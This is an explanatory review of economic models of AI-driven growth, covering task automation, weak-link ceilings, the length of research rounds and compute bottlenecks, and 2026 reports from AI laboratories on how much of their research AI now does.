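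In this model, output becomes infinite at a finite date if the economy can also accumulate capital, even if tasks are strong complements, additional data bring steeply diminishing returns and machines wear out quickly. Data never lose their value in the model, and they both improve existing machines and make it possible to automate more tasks.

This doesn't contradict the ceiling on output, because machines in the model can replace labour in every task, given enough data and capital. The model therefore doesn't cover tasks that machines cannot learn from data, or essential inputs, such as energy, that data cannot replace.

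*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, divides research into sectors linked by two feedback loops. Technology in one sector speeds up research in others, as better software can, and higher output pays for more research in every sector. Growth explodes if together these loops are stronger than the diminishing returns to ideas.

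In their simulation, based on trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors produce a singularity within six years, a much lower requirement than the 82% in the example above. Jones's model has one stock of ideas and one rate of diminishing returns, whereas in a network a fully automated sector can speed up research in the others. The paper finds that bottlenecks don't change the result if machines take over further tasks fast enough. The six-year estimate therefore depends on the pace of automation and the strength of the loops.

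### Which results depend on the form of the equations

Jones's condition for a singularity with partial automation and Erdil and Besiroglu's allowance for fixed inputs of almost a third of costs both require an elasticity of substitution (σ) of exactly 1. If σ is even slightly below 1 and some tasks cannot be automated, output has a ceiling, however strong the feedback loop is. Aghion and colleagues note that if σ is above 1, capital accumulation can produce a singularity under fairly general conditions, even without further automation, because people are no longer necessary for production.

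Whether a ceiling exists is less sensitive to the form of the equations. There is one whenever output per unit of an essential input has a limit, even if σ changes as the economy grows. The ceiling's height is much less certain, because economists estimate σ from small changes in the mix of inputs, while the formula applies that estimate to an economy with unlimited amounts of some of them.

All the conditions for an explosion also assume that research keeps getting harder at the same rate. Aghion and colleagues compare research to fishing, where a better fisherman cannot change what is in the pond. If useful ideas begin to run out, φ falls, and the loop may become too weak for a singularity. The equations also assume that investment and research take effect immediately, however short the doubling time becomes.

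When σ is close to 1, these differences take a very long time to matter. With σ at 0.9 and a fixed input that makes up 5% of today's costs, the ceiling is 39 doublings above today's output. The input's share of costs passes one half only after 30 doublings, when the economy is a billion times its present size.

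## Work that only people can do

Human labour could stay scarce while everything else multiplies. The population will probably stop growing this century, and people get better at a task only slowly. If 5% of the tasks people do today still required people, and all workers could move to those tasks, output could still double four to nine times. After that, it would grow only as fast as people got better at those tasks. Economists and AI researchers disagree about how soon machines will take over the last tasks, and about whether growth depends on them.

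### An economy made of tasks

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, treat production as a fixed list of tasks, such as tilling soil, painting cars or managing a factory. Either people or machines can do each one:

amount of a task done = ψₖ·K + ψₗ·L

K is the number of machines that firms assign to a task, and L is the number of workers. ψₖ is how much one machine gets done, and ψₗ is how much one worker gets done. Within a task, enough machines can replace any number of workers. Tasks replace each other much less easily, since extra ploughing doesn't make up for missing seed. Jones and Tonetti set the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, at 0.3.

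That is lower than Nordhaus's estimate for capital and labour, which was too close to 1 to show whether the true value was above or below it. Jones and Tonetti rely on a review of published estimates with a mean of 0.3, and on newer studies that give 0.4 to 0.7. They argue that the figure for tasks must be lower than the figure for capital and labour, because the capital-labour figure includes firms' freedom to hand whole tasks to machines. They also cite the share of US business income that goes to computers, which has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even though a chip holds 50 million times more transistors than in the 1970s. If σ were above 1, that share should have risen as computing became cheaper.

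A firm hands a task to machines once they do it more cheaply than workers. At the moment of the switch the two cost the same, so the switch itself adds nothing to output. The gain comes afterwards, because the task now improves at the pace of machines. Jones and Tonetti derive

productivity growth = baseline + machines' share of income × (machines' rate of improvement − people's rate of improvement)

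Productivity growth here means the growth in output that does not come from adding workers and machines. The baseline includes productivity growth from people getting better at their tasks and from all other sources, such as better-quality goods.

### Dating automation with ChatGPT

National accounts don't record which tasks machines do, so Jones and Tonetti used Deep Research, a ChatGPT tool that looks up sources and writes reports. For each industry, they asked it to list at least 100 essential tasks that people could in principle do and that firms needed in 1950 as much as today. They then asked it to estimate how much of each task machines did in each decade.

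By this count, machines did 33% of the tasks in US private business in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. Each year they took over about 1.7% of the tasks that people still did. In the computer industry the rate was 4.2%.

As in the previous section, automation raises output per worker by concentrating the same workforce on fewer tasks. The effect is the automation rate divided by (1 − σ), or 1.7%/0.7 ≈ 2.4% a year. Labour's measured efficiency rose by 2.3% a year between 1950 and 2023, so this concentration accounts for all of the rise and leaves a baseline of −0.1% a year. Since total productivity grew by 1.2% a year and machines received 35% of income on average, machines must have improved about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people.

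The official figures already remove the effect of longer schooling, which makes a baseline of roughly zero more plausible. Jones and Tonetti ask how much better today's graduates are at inverting matrices by hand than graduates were in 1950.

The calculation assumes that machines tend to take over tasks that use more labour than average. Jones and Tonetti base this on Moravec's paradox, the observation that work people find hard, such as long calculations, is often easy for machines, while walking and handling objects, which people do easily, are hard for them. If the assumption holds, 3.6 points is a minimum.

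### If automation had stopped in 1950

Jones and Tonetti then calculated what would have happened if machines had kept improving after 1950 without taking on any new tasks. US private business would have lost at least 87% of its productivity growth between 1950 and 2023. Machines would have become so good at their existing tasks that those tasks would have cost almost nothing, and the machines' share of income would have fallen from about a third to nearly zero. By the equation above, further improvement would then have added almost nothing to growth.

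The same exercise starting in 1987 removes 57% of productivity growth in car making, 50% in both retail and software, and 20% in computers. These losses are smaller partly because the freeze is shorter.

The 87% figure is sensitive to its assumptions. It drops to 57% if σ is 0.1 and rises to 134% if σ is 0.5, which would mean that productivity fell. It also relies on ChatGPT's history of a few hundred tasks. If machines took over tasks only half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, their lead over people would shrink from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and automation would explain almost nothing. In the January draft, Jones and Tonetti called the use of ChatGPT the key "weak link" in their results.

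### Unlimited free software

Jones (2026) observes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that people have 100 million times more transistors on their desks than in the 1970s but are not 100 million times more productive. A computer inverts a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

Software, for example, makes up about 2% of US GDP. If it became free and unlimited while everything else stayed the same, GDP would rise by 0.9% at σ = 0.3, 2% at σ = 0.5 and 6% at σ = 0.75, according to the fixed-input formula in the previous section. The gains are limited because most spending goes on other things, and unlimited software does not by itself produce more of them.

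Jones also considers all cognitive work, meaning anything a remote worker with a computer could do, and assumes it makes up a third of GDP. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a summary by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's essay, puts the resulting gain at 19%. The figure assumes that the displaced office workers do no other work. If they all took up the remaining human work and doubled its supply, the same equations would give 48%.

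These examples hold every other task fixed, but unlimited software would soon change those tasks too, because some of it would control robots and some would help design better ones. Jones and Tonetti treat the examples as a warm-up for a model in which automation leads to further automation.

### Two simulated futures

In the full model, part of output pays for research. The resulting ideas make machines better at every task, so machines take over more tasks and output rises again. New ideas also make people more productive, but only by 0.5% a year, which Jones and Tonetti chose by introspection. They try three assumptions about the hardest tasks: machines eventually do all of them, about 3% of tasks stay human forever, or the human share keeps shrinking without reaching zero.

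If machines keep improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, as they have in US business since 1950, growth in income per person rises from 2% to only 2.5% by 2075. In 2060, people are 13% richer than they would be with steady growth. All three assumptions give almost the same path for 75 years. After that, growth explodes in the first case and sinks towards 0.5% in the second.

The other simulation assumes that the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, where machines improved 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some tasks always need people. The simulation starts in 2020 with growth at twice its real rate, so the time it takes to reach infinite income, about 40 years, is more informative than the date.

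If the human share shrinks without reaching zero, the outcome depends on the strength of the feedback loop, roughly

loop strength = [people's improvement + automation rate/(1−σ)] / growth of total output

As in the previous section, growth can explode if this value exceeds 1. Jones and Tonetti get 2.06 for the computer case and 0.95 for the continuation of history. At 0.95, growth eventually settles at 19% a year if the population grows by 1% a year, though only after a very long time. If the population is constant, growth falls to zero. Since the UN expects the world population to peak this century, the constant-population result may be more relevant.

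A loop strength of 2.06 gives hyperbolic growth with B = 1.06. Starting from 4.2% growth, the simple hyperbolic equation would reach infinity in 23 years. The full simulation takes 40 years, and Jones and Tonetti attribute the slow pace to weak links.

In Jones's slides from May, growth in the fast case reaches 13%, up from almost 10% in the March draft. Jones and Tonetti released another version of the paper in November. According to HeadTopics' *Economistas revisan proyecciones de crecimiento por inteligencia artificial*, Jones, who had recently joined the AI company Anthropic, presented moderate simulations at a Brown University conference. In these, US growth rises from 2.1% in 2020 to 3.2% in 2050 and 4.8% in 2075. This halves the doubling time in 2075, from about 28 years in the March draft to 14. But income in 2050 is still only 15% above trend, and the explosion does not come until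 about 2150.

### How many doublings are left if some tasks stay human

The size limit follows from the same model. Suppose people at first do all tasks and divide their time evenly among them. Machines then become able to do unlimited amounts of all tasks except a share f, which only people can do.

Two things raise output. Free tasks no longer hold production back, which multiplies output by f^(−σ/(1−σ)), as in the previous section. And if the freed workers move to the remaining tasks, each of those gets 1/f times as much labour, which multiplies output by another 1/f. The total gain is

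largest output / present output = f^(−1/(1−σ))

If people must do 5% of the work (f = 5%) and other work can barely substitute for it (σ close to 0), output can rise 20-fold when workers can move into that 5%, but not at all when they can't. With σ = 0.5, output can rise 400-fold when workers can move and 20-fold when they can't. The table gives the number of doublings in each case.

| Share of tasks that stays human | Workers move, σ near 0 | Workers move, σ = 0.3 | Workers move, σ = 0.5 | Workers stay, σ near 0 | Workers stay, σ = 0.3 | Workers stay, σ = 0.5 |
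|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.3 | 3.3 | 4.6 | 0 | 1.0 | 2.3 |
| 5% | 4.3 | 6.2 | 8.6 | 0 | 1.9 | 4.3 |
| 1% | 6.6 | 9.5 | 13.3 | 0 | 2.8 | 6.6 |

Binder, who expects a fully automated economy to double in about a year, answers the weak-link argument by arguing that if only one task in 20 still needed people, everyone could do that task and output could rise 20-fold. This is the case in which workers move and σ is near 0. The estimate is cautious, because any ability to substitute other tasks for the human one would raise the ceiling. But it assumes that software engineers can become nurses and electricians. Many could not do so within a few years, so the true limit lies between the two halves of the table and rises as people retrain.

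The table is roughly right if people keep 5% of the tasks they do now. But machines already do 81% of the tasks on ChatGPT's list for US business. If people keep 5% of the whole list, much of the gain has already happened, and output could rise only about 8.5-fold from today, or three doublings, at σ = 0.3 with workers free to move.

Even a ceiling of 20 times today's output would prevent most of the acceleration in the hyperbolic model. If B = 0.5 and growth slows as output approaches the ceiling, the doubling time would fall from 20 years to about 11 and then lengthen again. With a ceiling of 400 times today's output, it would fall to about two and a half years. Once the economy reaches either ceiling, output per person rises only as fast as people get better at the tasks that only they can do. If they improve by 0.5% a year, output per person doubles in 139 years.

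### Why human services become expensive

Long before the economy reached the ceiling, the remaining human work would take up a growing part of spending. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who described it in the 1960s. Playing a string quartet takes four musicians the same number of minutes as it did two centuries ago. Musicians' wages still have to keep up with wages in industries where productivity has risen, or few people would become musicians. Concerts therefore become more expensive relative to manufactured goods.

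If machines did 95% of tasks for free and σ were near 0, average real wages could rise 20-fold, and an hour of childcare would cost 20 times as much in terms of other goods and services. Parents could afford it because their incomes would have risen by the same factor. But almost all spending would go to human work, so total growth would depend on how fast the productivity of carers and teachers rose, however fast factories improved. For this reason, capital's share of income eventually falls to zero in the simulation where 3% of tasks stay human.

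### Whether machines will take over the last tasks in time

Jones and Tonetti give examples of work that people may keep for several decades: helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class, negotiating a delicate deal and playing professional sport. In the May slides, Jones adds that self-driving cars are still spreading more than 20 years after the 2005 race held by DARPA, the US defence research agency. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists. There are now more radiologists, and they are better paid, because their job involves much more than reading scans.

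The blog Bayesian Investor argues that such precedents no longer apply, because earlier machines did one job each, whereas recent AI systems transfer what they learn from one task to another. The data behind the simulations end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show the effect. The blog expects robots with general human-level skills around the end of this decade and, by about 2030, machines that outperform people at every task growth depends on. It predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's faster simulation, and expects energy rather than labour to be among the limits on growth by then.

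The two sides disagree mostly about the automation rate. At the historical 1.7% a year, the human share of tasks would take 78 years to fall from 19% to 5%. At the computer industry's 4.2%, it would take 32 years. To reach 5% by the end of 2030, machines would have to take over more than a quarter of the remaining tasks every year. Bayesian Investor's main evidence is the rapid rise in the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, along with similar trends on other tests, nearly all of them cognitive. These trends are a good reason to expect office work to change faster than it did between 1950 and 2023. They are much weaker evidence about rewiring a house, where a robot also has to be cheap, strong and safe.

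Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, criticises the model for assuming that a single stock of ideas makes machines better at all tasks together, so nobody can aim research at the tasks that hold output back. In reality, the more people spend on a bottleneck, the more an inventor can earn by removing it. This objection is sound, but inventors had the same incentive after 1950, and the measured automation rate already includes their efforts. The objection would raise the forecast only if the incentive became stronger or AI made targeted research more productive.

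Coey thinks AI may do the latter. It can search and combine earlier work, which would weaken the diminishing returns that Jones and Tonetti take from historical data. Their model also does not separate ideas about AI from other ideas, so it can't represent AI that improves AI. Coey also suggests adding "digital workers" as a third input. Machines in the model can already replace people completely within a task, so this would change less than it seems to. Digital workers would matter if they could do tasks that other machines can't, or if firms could increase their number faster. Coey concedes that proposing such extensions is far easier than building them.

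Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, accept that AI capabilities are exploding but still call growth above 10% "extremely unlikely" within 10 to 15 years. They consider 4% to 5% more reasonable, and make no claim about 2080 or 2100. Double-digit growth would need fast automation across the whole economy and continued high spending on what machines produce. Both conditions fail if people spend their extra income on "relational" goods, where human contact is part of what they pay for, or if many jobs are too messy to automate completely. Better robots would not remove the first obstacle, because customers might still prefer a person.

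### Whether growth needs them at all

Steel production depends on childcare only indirectly, because steelworkers who are parents need it to work. If machines did all the work of mining ore, running furnaces, generating power and building more machines, that link would disappear, and steel production could keep growing regardless of the number of nursery teachers.

Jones and Tonetti's model has a single final good that people consume, invest in machines and spend on research, so a shortfall in any task, including childcare, holds back machines and research as much as consumption. The model therefore excludes an economy where only consumer services need people, in which factories and research could grow past the limit set by human labor.

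*We Won't Be Missed* (2025), by the economist Pascual Restrepo, divides work into two kinds, bottleneck and supplementary. Work is a bottleneck if unlimited growth in output requires unlimited growth in either the amount of that work or the value of an extra hour of it. Other work is supplementary because it adds to output, but output can grow without it. Restrepo assumes that computers can do any human work, given enough computing power. In his model, as computing power expands, computers take over all the bottleneck work, while people may keep some supplementary work. Wages end up equal to the cost of the computing power needed to replace a worker, and labour's share of income goes to zero.

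In *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, Bara (2025) drops the assumption that computers need similar amounts of computation for all work. The paper divides tasks into cognitive and physical ones and assumes that an hour of physical work takes ten million times as much computation as an hour of cognitive work. In a numerical example where computing power grows by 22% a year, machines take over cognitive work after 11.5 years and physical work after 92 years. If machines can never do some essential physical task, people permanently keep a fixed share of income.

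The 92-year wait comes from an example and is not a forecast. Bara first puts the world's AI capacity at about 10²² operations per second, but the example uses 10²² operations per year. Correcting the unit would cut the wait to about six years. The example also covers only about 500,000 full-time workers, and a realistic workforce would lengthen the wait again.

Physical work also does not stop growth in Bara's example. The example sets the elasticity of substitution (σ) between cognitive and physical work at exactly 1, so output keeps growing at about half the rate of computing power even if the supply of physical labour never changes. A task that continues to require people caps output only if σ is below 1 and the task is a bottleneck in production. Caring for children probably meets the first condition but not the second. Maintaining power lines could meet both until robots can do it.

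This distinction also affects what "output" means. If people value childcare highly and cannot replace it with goods, GDP may grow slowly while the production of steel, energy and machines doubles every few years. Jones and Tonetti's ceiling would then apply to GDP, but industry would face only physical limits. However, Moll and Imas's conditions for explosive growth include buyers for the output and firms willing to invest in producing it.

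### What economists and forecasters expect

For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute and its partners surveyed 69 economists, 52 experts from AI companies and policy organisations, 38 forecasters with strong records and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The median respondent in every group expected the US economy to grow 2.5% a year, compared with 1.7% to 2.0% in standard forecasts. At 2.5%, the economy doubles every 28 years.

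Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) also gives economists' forecasts for a rapid-progress scenario, in which AI systems surpass people at many cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. In that scenario, economists expected annual growth of 3.5% by 2050 and a labour force participation rate of 55%, or about ten million fewer jobs. At that growth rate, an economy doubles every 20 years, which is about the pace of the world economy today.

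Only 5.2% of the variation in the answers came from disagreement about how capable AI would become. The rest came from different views of what a given level of AI would do to the economy, which is the question weak-link models address. The scenario covers "many" tasks rather than all, so these forecasts don't show what economists would expect from full automation.

Opinion seems to have moved since. HeadTopics reports from the Brown University conference that most economists who study the subject systematically now regard explosive growth as a possible scenario, whereas a year earlier they expected only small gains. NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026) describes a tool, published by Anthropic in September 2026, that lets users choose their own assumptions. In the tool's extreme case, US GDP grows at more than seven times its present pace.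 At that rate it would double about every five years, though Anthropic does not say how likely this case is. Moll and Imas have bet that US growth per person will stay below 15% in every year through 2033.

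## How long each round of research takes

In the growth equations so far, every gain feeds back into growth immediately. But when an AI system designs its successor, the successor cannot contribute to research until it has been trained, and a better chip cannot be used until it has been manufactured. Ord calls the time taken by one cycle of this feedback loop its generation time, and shows that growth cannot become infinite at a finite date unless the generation time falls towards zero. Limited computing power and research tasks that still need people can also weaken the loop, however long each cycle takes.

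### The convergence condition

Suppose that A measures how capable or efficient AI systems are, and that its rate of improvement depends only on its present level:

dA/dt = f(A)

A small gain dA then takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up these times gives the length of the whole climb from today's level, A₀, to infinity:

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to ∞

If the integral converges, its value is the time of the singularity, provided f stays above zero so that progress doesn't stop on the way. If the integral diverges, A never becomes infinite. Mathematicians call this test Osgood's criterion, and *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) also applies it to AI.

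For hyperbolic growth, f(A) = A^(1+B), and the integral converges for every positive B. In Ord's earlier example, the growth rate rises only with the logarithm of size, so f(A) = A·log(A) and the integral diverges. Its value up to a given level A is log(log(A)) minus a constant, which rises extremely slowly but without limit. The solution is double-exponential growth, A = A₀^(e^t).

Under this equation, the rate of doubling itself doubles at regular intervals. If A starts at 2 and first doubles in 20 years, it doubles twice in the next 20 years, four times in the 20 after that, and then eight times. After 200 years it has doubled 1,023 times. Hyperbolic growth with B = 0.5 and the same first doubling reaches infinity after 68 years.

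Ord thinks this equation could describe AI research if A is the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution rises with the logarithm of that number, because researchers learn a little from one another. But only a narrow range of such equations avoids a singularity. Growth with f(A) = A·log(A)² already reaches one.

The condition depends on f at every level up to infinity, so no finite amount of data can settle whether a singularity is coming. For example, if A grows by 10% in the first month, 20% in the second, 30% in the third, and so on, it grows roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months. This is finite on every date, though the first few months may look like the start of a singularity.

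### Rounds of fixed length

AI developers improve their systems in rounds. If every round takes the same time, only a finite number of rounds can finish before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount to A, so A is still finite on that date, however large the gains.

The table compares a quantity that squares every three months with one that gains 1 per round. For the second quantity, the first round takes three months and each later round takes half as long as the one before.

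| Time since the start | Squares every three months | Gains 1 per round, rounds halve in length |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 months | 4 | 3 |
| 4 hours before 6 months | 4 | 12 |
| 6 months | 16 | infinite |
| 1 year | 65,536 | |
| 2 years | about 10⁷⁷ | |
| 5 years | a number with 315,653 digits | |

The first quantity doubles once in the first round, twice in the second and 128 times in the eighth, when it doubles about every 17 hours. Its doubling time shrinks towards zero, but there is still no singularity because the rounds never get shorter.

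Ord proves that a singularity in such a process requires both that the lengths of all future rounds add up to a finite time and that A grows without bound. If the nth round takes 1/n years, the total time is infinite, so there is no singularity however much each round adds to A. If it takes 1/n^1.01 years, the total is about 101 years, and even gains in A that shrink as 1/n are enough for a singularity.

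The roboticist Hans Moravec found the same threshold for computers that design their successors. Suppose the first generation takes two years. If the nth generation is n² times as fast as the first, infinitely many generations take a total of 3.3 years. If it is only n times as fast, the total time is infinite.

A fixed delay also prevents a singularity in continuous equations such as Roodman's. In the example economy with B = 0.5, a one-year delay would hardly matter for decades, but it would become decisive after about nine doublings, when the doubling time drops below a year.

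Ord considers it very unlikely that generation times can come arbitrarily close to zero. If they settle at some minimum and each round multiplies A by the same factor, growth becomes exponential, with

doubling time = generation time / log₂(gain per round)

With three-month rounds, A doubles every 11 months if each round adds 20%, every three months if each round doubles it, and every 27 days if each round multiplies it by ten. A minimum time per round therefore rules out a singularity, but it limits the growth rate only if the gain per round also has a maximum.

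Ord therefore expects AI progress to accelerate only while automation keeps shortening each round of research. Even a constant tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress every year.

### What sets the length of a round

Feedback loops in AI research take from seconds to decades. An AI agent can redesign its scaffold (the software that gives a model tools and instructions) in seconds. Better methods for pretraining, the long first stage of training, take months to develop. A successor to extreme-ultraviolet lithography, which prints the most advanced chips, would take decades. Ord expects the shortest loops to run out of gains quickly, because each improves only a small part of what makes AI good at research.

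*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) divides the process into three loops and estimates the chance that each could accelerate progress by itself once AI has automated the work. The estimates leave out regulation and other human obstacles.

| Loop | What AI improves | Main delay | Chance of acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Algorithms, training data and other software | About 3 months to train a new leading model, much less for later fine-tuning | about 50% |
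| Chip technology | The quality of chips | Months to bring new technology into factories, and many months to print enough chips | about 65% |
| Chip production | The number of chips | Years to build new factories | about 80% |

Software progress is the fastest loop but also the least likely to sustain itself, because it depends on new ideas, which get harder to find. Twice as many robots can build roughly twice as many robots and factories without any new ideas, so this loop may have the strongest feedback even though it has the longest delays.

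New chip designs can go into production within weeks. But Davidson and colleagues estimate that factories would need about a year to print as many new chips as already existed, based on Nvidia's revenue from AI chips, which was doubling about every 12 months. Planning adds to the delay. In an October 2026 interview described in Big Technology's *Far from RSI?*, Google's chief executive Sundar Pichai said the company's computing power at the time resulted from decisions made in 2024.

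These delays could shrink. AI might find faster ways to build chip factories, and more efficient algorithms can shorten a training run, although a laboratory can instead use the gain to train a larger model in the same three months. Davidson and colleagues put the theoretical limit at a doubling of effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) every day or so, about 100 times the recent pace, but they do not forecast that speed.

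80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* notes that few people still think the overnight intelligence explosion discussed by early writers is plausible, because experiments and training runs take time. It cites Davidson's estimate that automation would most likely compress three years of AI progress into one. If that progress matched recent rates, the number of AI systems that a given set of chips can run would rise 27-fold in a year, or about 2.3-fold per three-month round.

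### Whether researchers can replace computing power

Short rounds do not help if each one achieves less than the last. A laboratory that automates its research can run more AI researchers whenever its software becomes more efficient, but those researchers also need computing power for experiments. If careful thought can't replace those experiments, a fixed supply of chips eventually limits progress.

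Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, model this with the equation

dA/dt = θ·A^φ·F(K, L)^λ

A is the quality of algorithms, and θ sets the overall pace. F is research effort, which combines computing power for experiments (K) with the labour of human and AI researchers (L). As in Jones's model, φ describes how existing ideas affect the search for new ones. λ is at most 1 and is lower if researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's work. Better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, so L grows with A while K stays fixed.

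Whether progress explodes depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between computing power and labour:

| σ | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | φ + λ > 1 |
| Exactly 1 | φ + (1 − γ)·λ > 1, where γ is the weight of computing power in research |
| Below 1 | φ > 1 |

If σ is below 1, computing power caps research effort, no matter how many AI researchers there are. An explosion then requires φ above 1. But if φ were above 1, a constant number of human researchers could have caused an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

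One estimate of σ uses 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. This gives σ = 2.58, which would make researchers and computing power good substitutes.

The second estimate is based on the number of experiments instead of raw computing power. Large models may behave differently from small ones, so researchers may have to test ideas at close to full scale. As leading models grew, each such experiment became more expensive, even though computation became cheaper. With this change, the estimate of σ is −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

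The data can't show which of the two estimates is right. Whitfill and Wu had only one report of how OpenAI divided its spending in 2024, and assumed that every company in every year used a third as much computing power for research as for training. The second estimate relies especially heavily on this guess, because a constant ratio implies that the number of full-scale experiments a company could run never changed.

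Even with a moderate elasticity (σ = 0.5), the fixed-input formula implies that unlimited free AI researchers would only double research output if experiments make up half of research costs.

### Efficiency and the remaining human work

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, examines the other bottleneck, research tasks that AI cannot yet do. In this model, AI progress has two parts. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much of that work it does per unit of computing power. With a fixed number of chips and human researchers, progress explodes only if both of these ratios are above 1:

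efficiency returns = growth rate of efficiency / growth rate of research input

capability returns = rate at which the human-only share shrinks / [(1 − σ) × growth rate of research input]

Here σ, the elasticity of substitution between research tasks, is below 1. If efficiency improves fast enough but capability does not, AI needs less and less computing power for its own tasks, but the human tasks limit total research output. If capability improves fast enough but efficiency does not, the same computing power has to cover more and more tasks, so the supply of AI labour grows too slowly.

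Tadepalli estimates that AI efficiency has grown at a continuous rate of 0.92 a year (about 2.5-fold) and research staff at 0.86. The efficiency returns are therefore 0.92/0.86, or 1.07, which is barely enough because each doubling of cumulative research makes AI only about 2.1 times as efficient.

No one has a full list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli infers capability from time horizons. An AI system's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the system completes half the time. The evaluation organisation METR found that time horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023. Given how the tasks in METR's tests vary in length, each doubling automates about 60% of the remaining human work. Better software accounts for 46% of the growth in time horizons, and more computing power for the rest. With σ = 0.61, the capability returns are 3.45.

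Both conditions hold in 49% of simulations that vary the inputs within their ranges of uncertainty. Capability alone is sufficient in 37%, efficiency alone in 7%, and neither in 7%. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as a probability because the data are weak. Estimates of efficiency growth, the most important input, range from 9% a year to more than threefold.

Efficiency would also accelerate slowly with returns of 1.07. Once AI labour dominates research, Tadepalli's equations imply hyperbolic growth in efficiency with B of at most 0.065, so each doubling takes at least 96% as long as the last. Halving the doubling time would take at least 15 doublings. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites higher estimates of the returns to AI research, between 1.2 and 1.9. At 1.9, each doubling could take as little as 72% as long as the last.

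The model counts only the computing power that runs AI researchers, not what experiments use. If Whitfill and Wu's second estimate is right, the explosion could therefore fail even with both ratios above 1.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, try to measure the whole loop. They calculate that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each one-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many AI tests, made AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate for the period since coding agents launched is 9% per point. The loop seems to be getting stronger, so they do not rule out an acceleration soon.

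### What the laboratories reported in autumn 2026

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its progress had not sped up significantly, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The laboratory's internal capability index had risen steadily, although one new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend. The laboratory attributed that score to more computing power and organisational investment.

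In October, Google co-founder Sergey Brin said the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill", referring to recursive self-improvement, according to Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google*. Later that month, chief executive Sundar Pichai said Google was "pretty far from the end state of RSI".

In late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who had become head of Google DeepMind in August, told the Financial Times that self-improvement was driving the recent leap in the lab's models' capabilities (Mathur, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*). He also credited self-improvement with faster model development (Mint, 2026, *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief*).

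Neither account of the interview gives a measurement, so the October report is the stronger evidence. The two statements may still be compatible. If each advance takes more research than the last, AI could contribute a great deal to new models while the overall trend stays steady.

Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February (*Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Favaro and Wright, 2026). According to Tadepalli, Anthropic divided the work into 378 categories, weighted each by the staff time spent on it, and rated how far AI had automated it. Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings, and the company did not publish the list of tasks.

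Anthropic's figures on code are much larger. Business Standard's *Recursive self-improvement explained* (2026) reports that by May its engineers were merging about eight times as much code per day as in 2024. In a survey, staff typically estimated that AI made them four times as productive. Anthropic noted that these numbers probably overstate the real gain. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...* (2026) reports that the code figure had passed 45 times the 2024 level by the third quarter.

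The 26% figure implies a much smaller gain. Suppose Claude did this work in unlimited amounts for free and all researchers moved to the other 74%. Research output would rise by 35% if tasks could not replace each other at all, and about 2.2-fold with Tadepalli's σ of 0.61. The true gain is probably smaller, because supervision takes time.

At Google DeepMind, 12% of code changes needed no human contribution. The same calculation gives a gain of 14% there if tasks cannot replace each other, which could easily go unnoticed in a trend. The two companies' percentages are not directly comparable, because one is a share of code changes and the other a share of staff time.

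The rise in Anthropic's figure since February is more informative than its level, because Tadepalli's capability condition depends on how fast the human share shrinks. But six months of ratings by the company's own models are a weak basis for a forecast.

### From AI progress to economic growth

None of these figures measures how fast the economy can double. Davidson and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year, or 3.3 doublings. At that pace, it would double about 73 times in the 22 years the world economy takes to double once.

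Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capabilities that help AI improve algorithms from the broad ones that most economic work requires. Progress could accelerate in the narrow capabilities but not in the broad ones. Programming and algorithm design suit AI training because a computer can check many of the results, which is harder to do for work such as nursing or negotiation.

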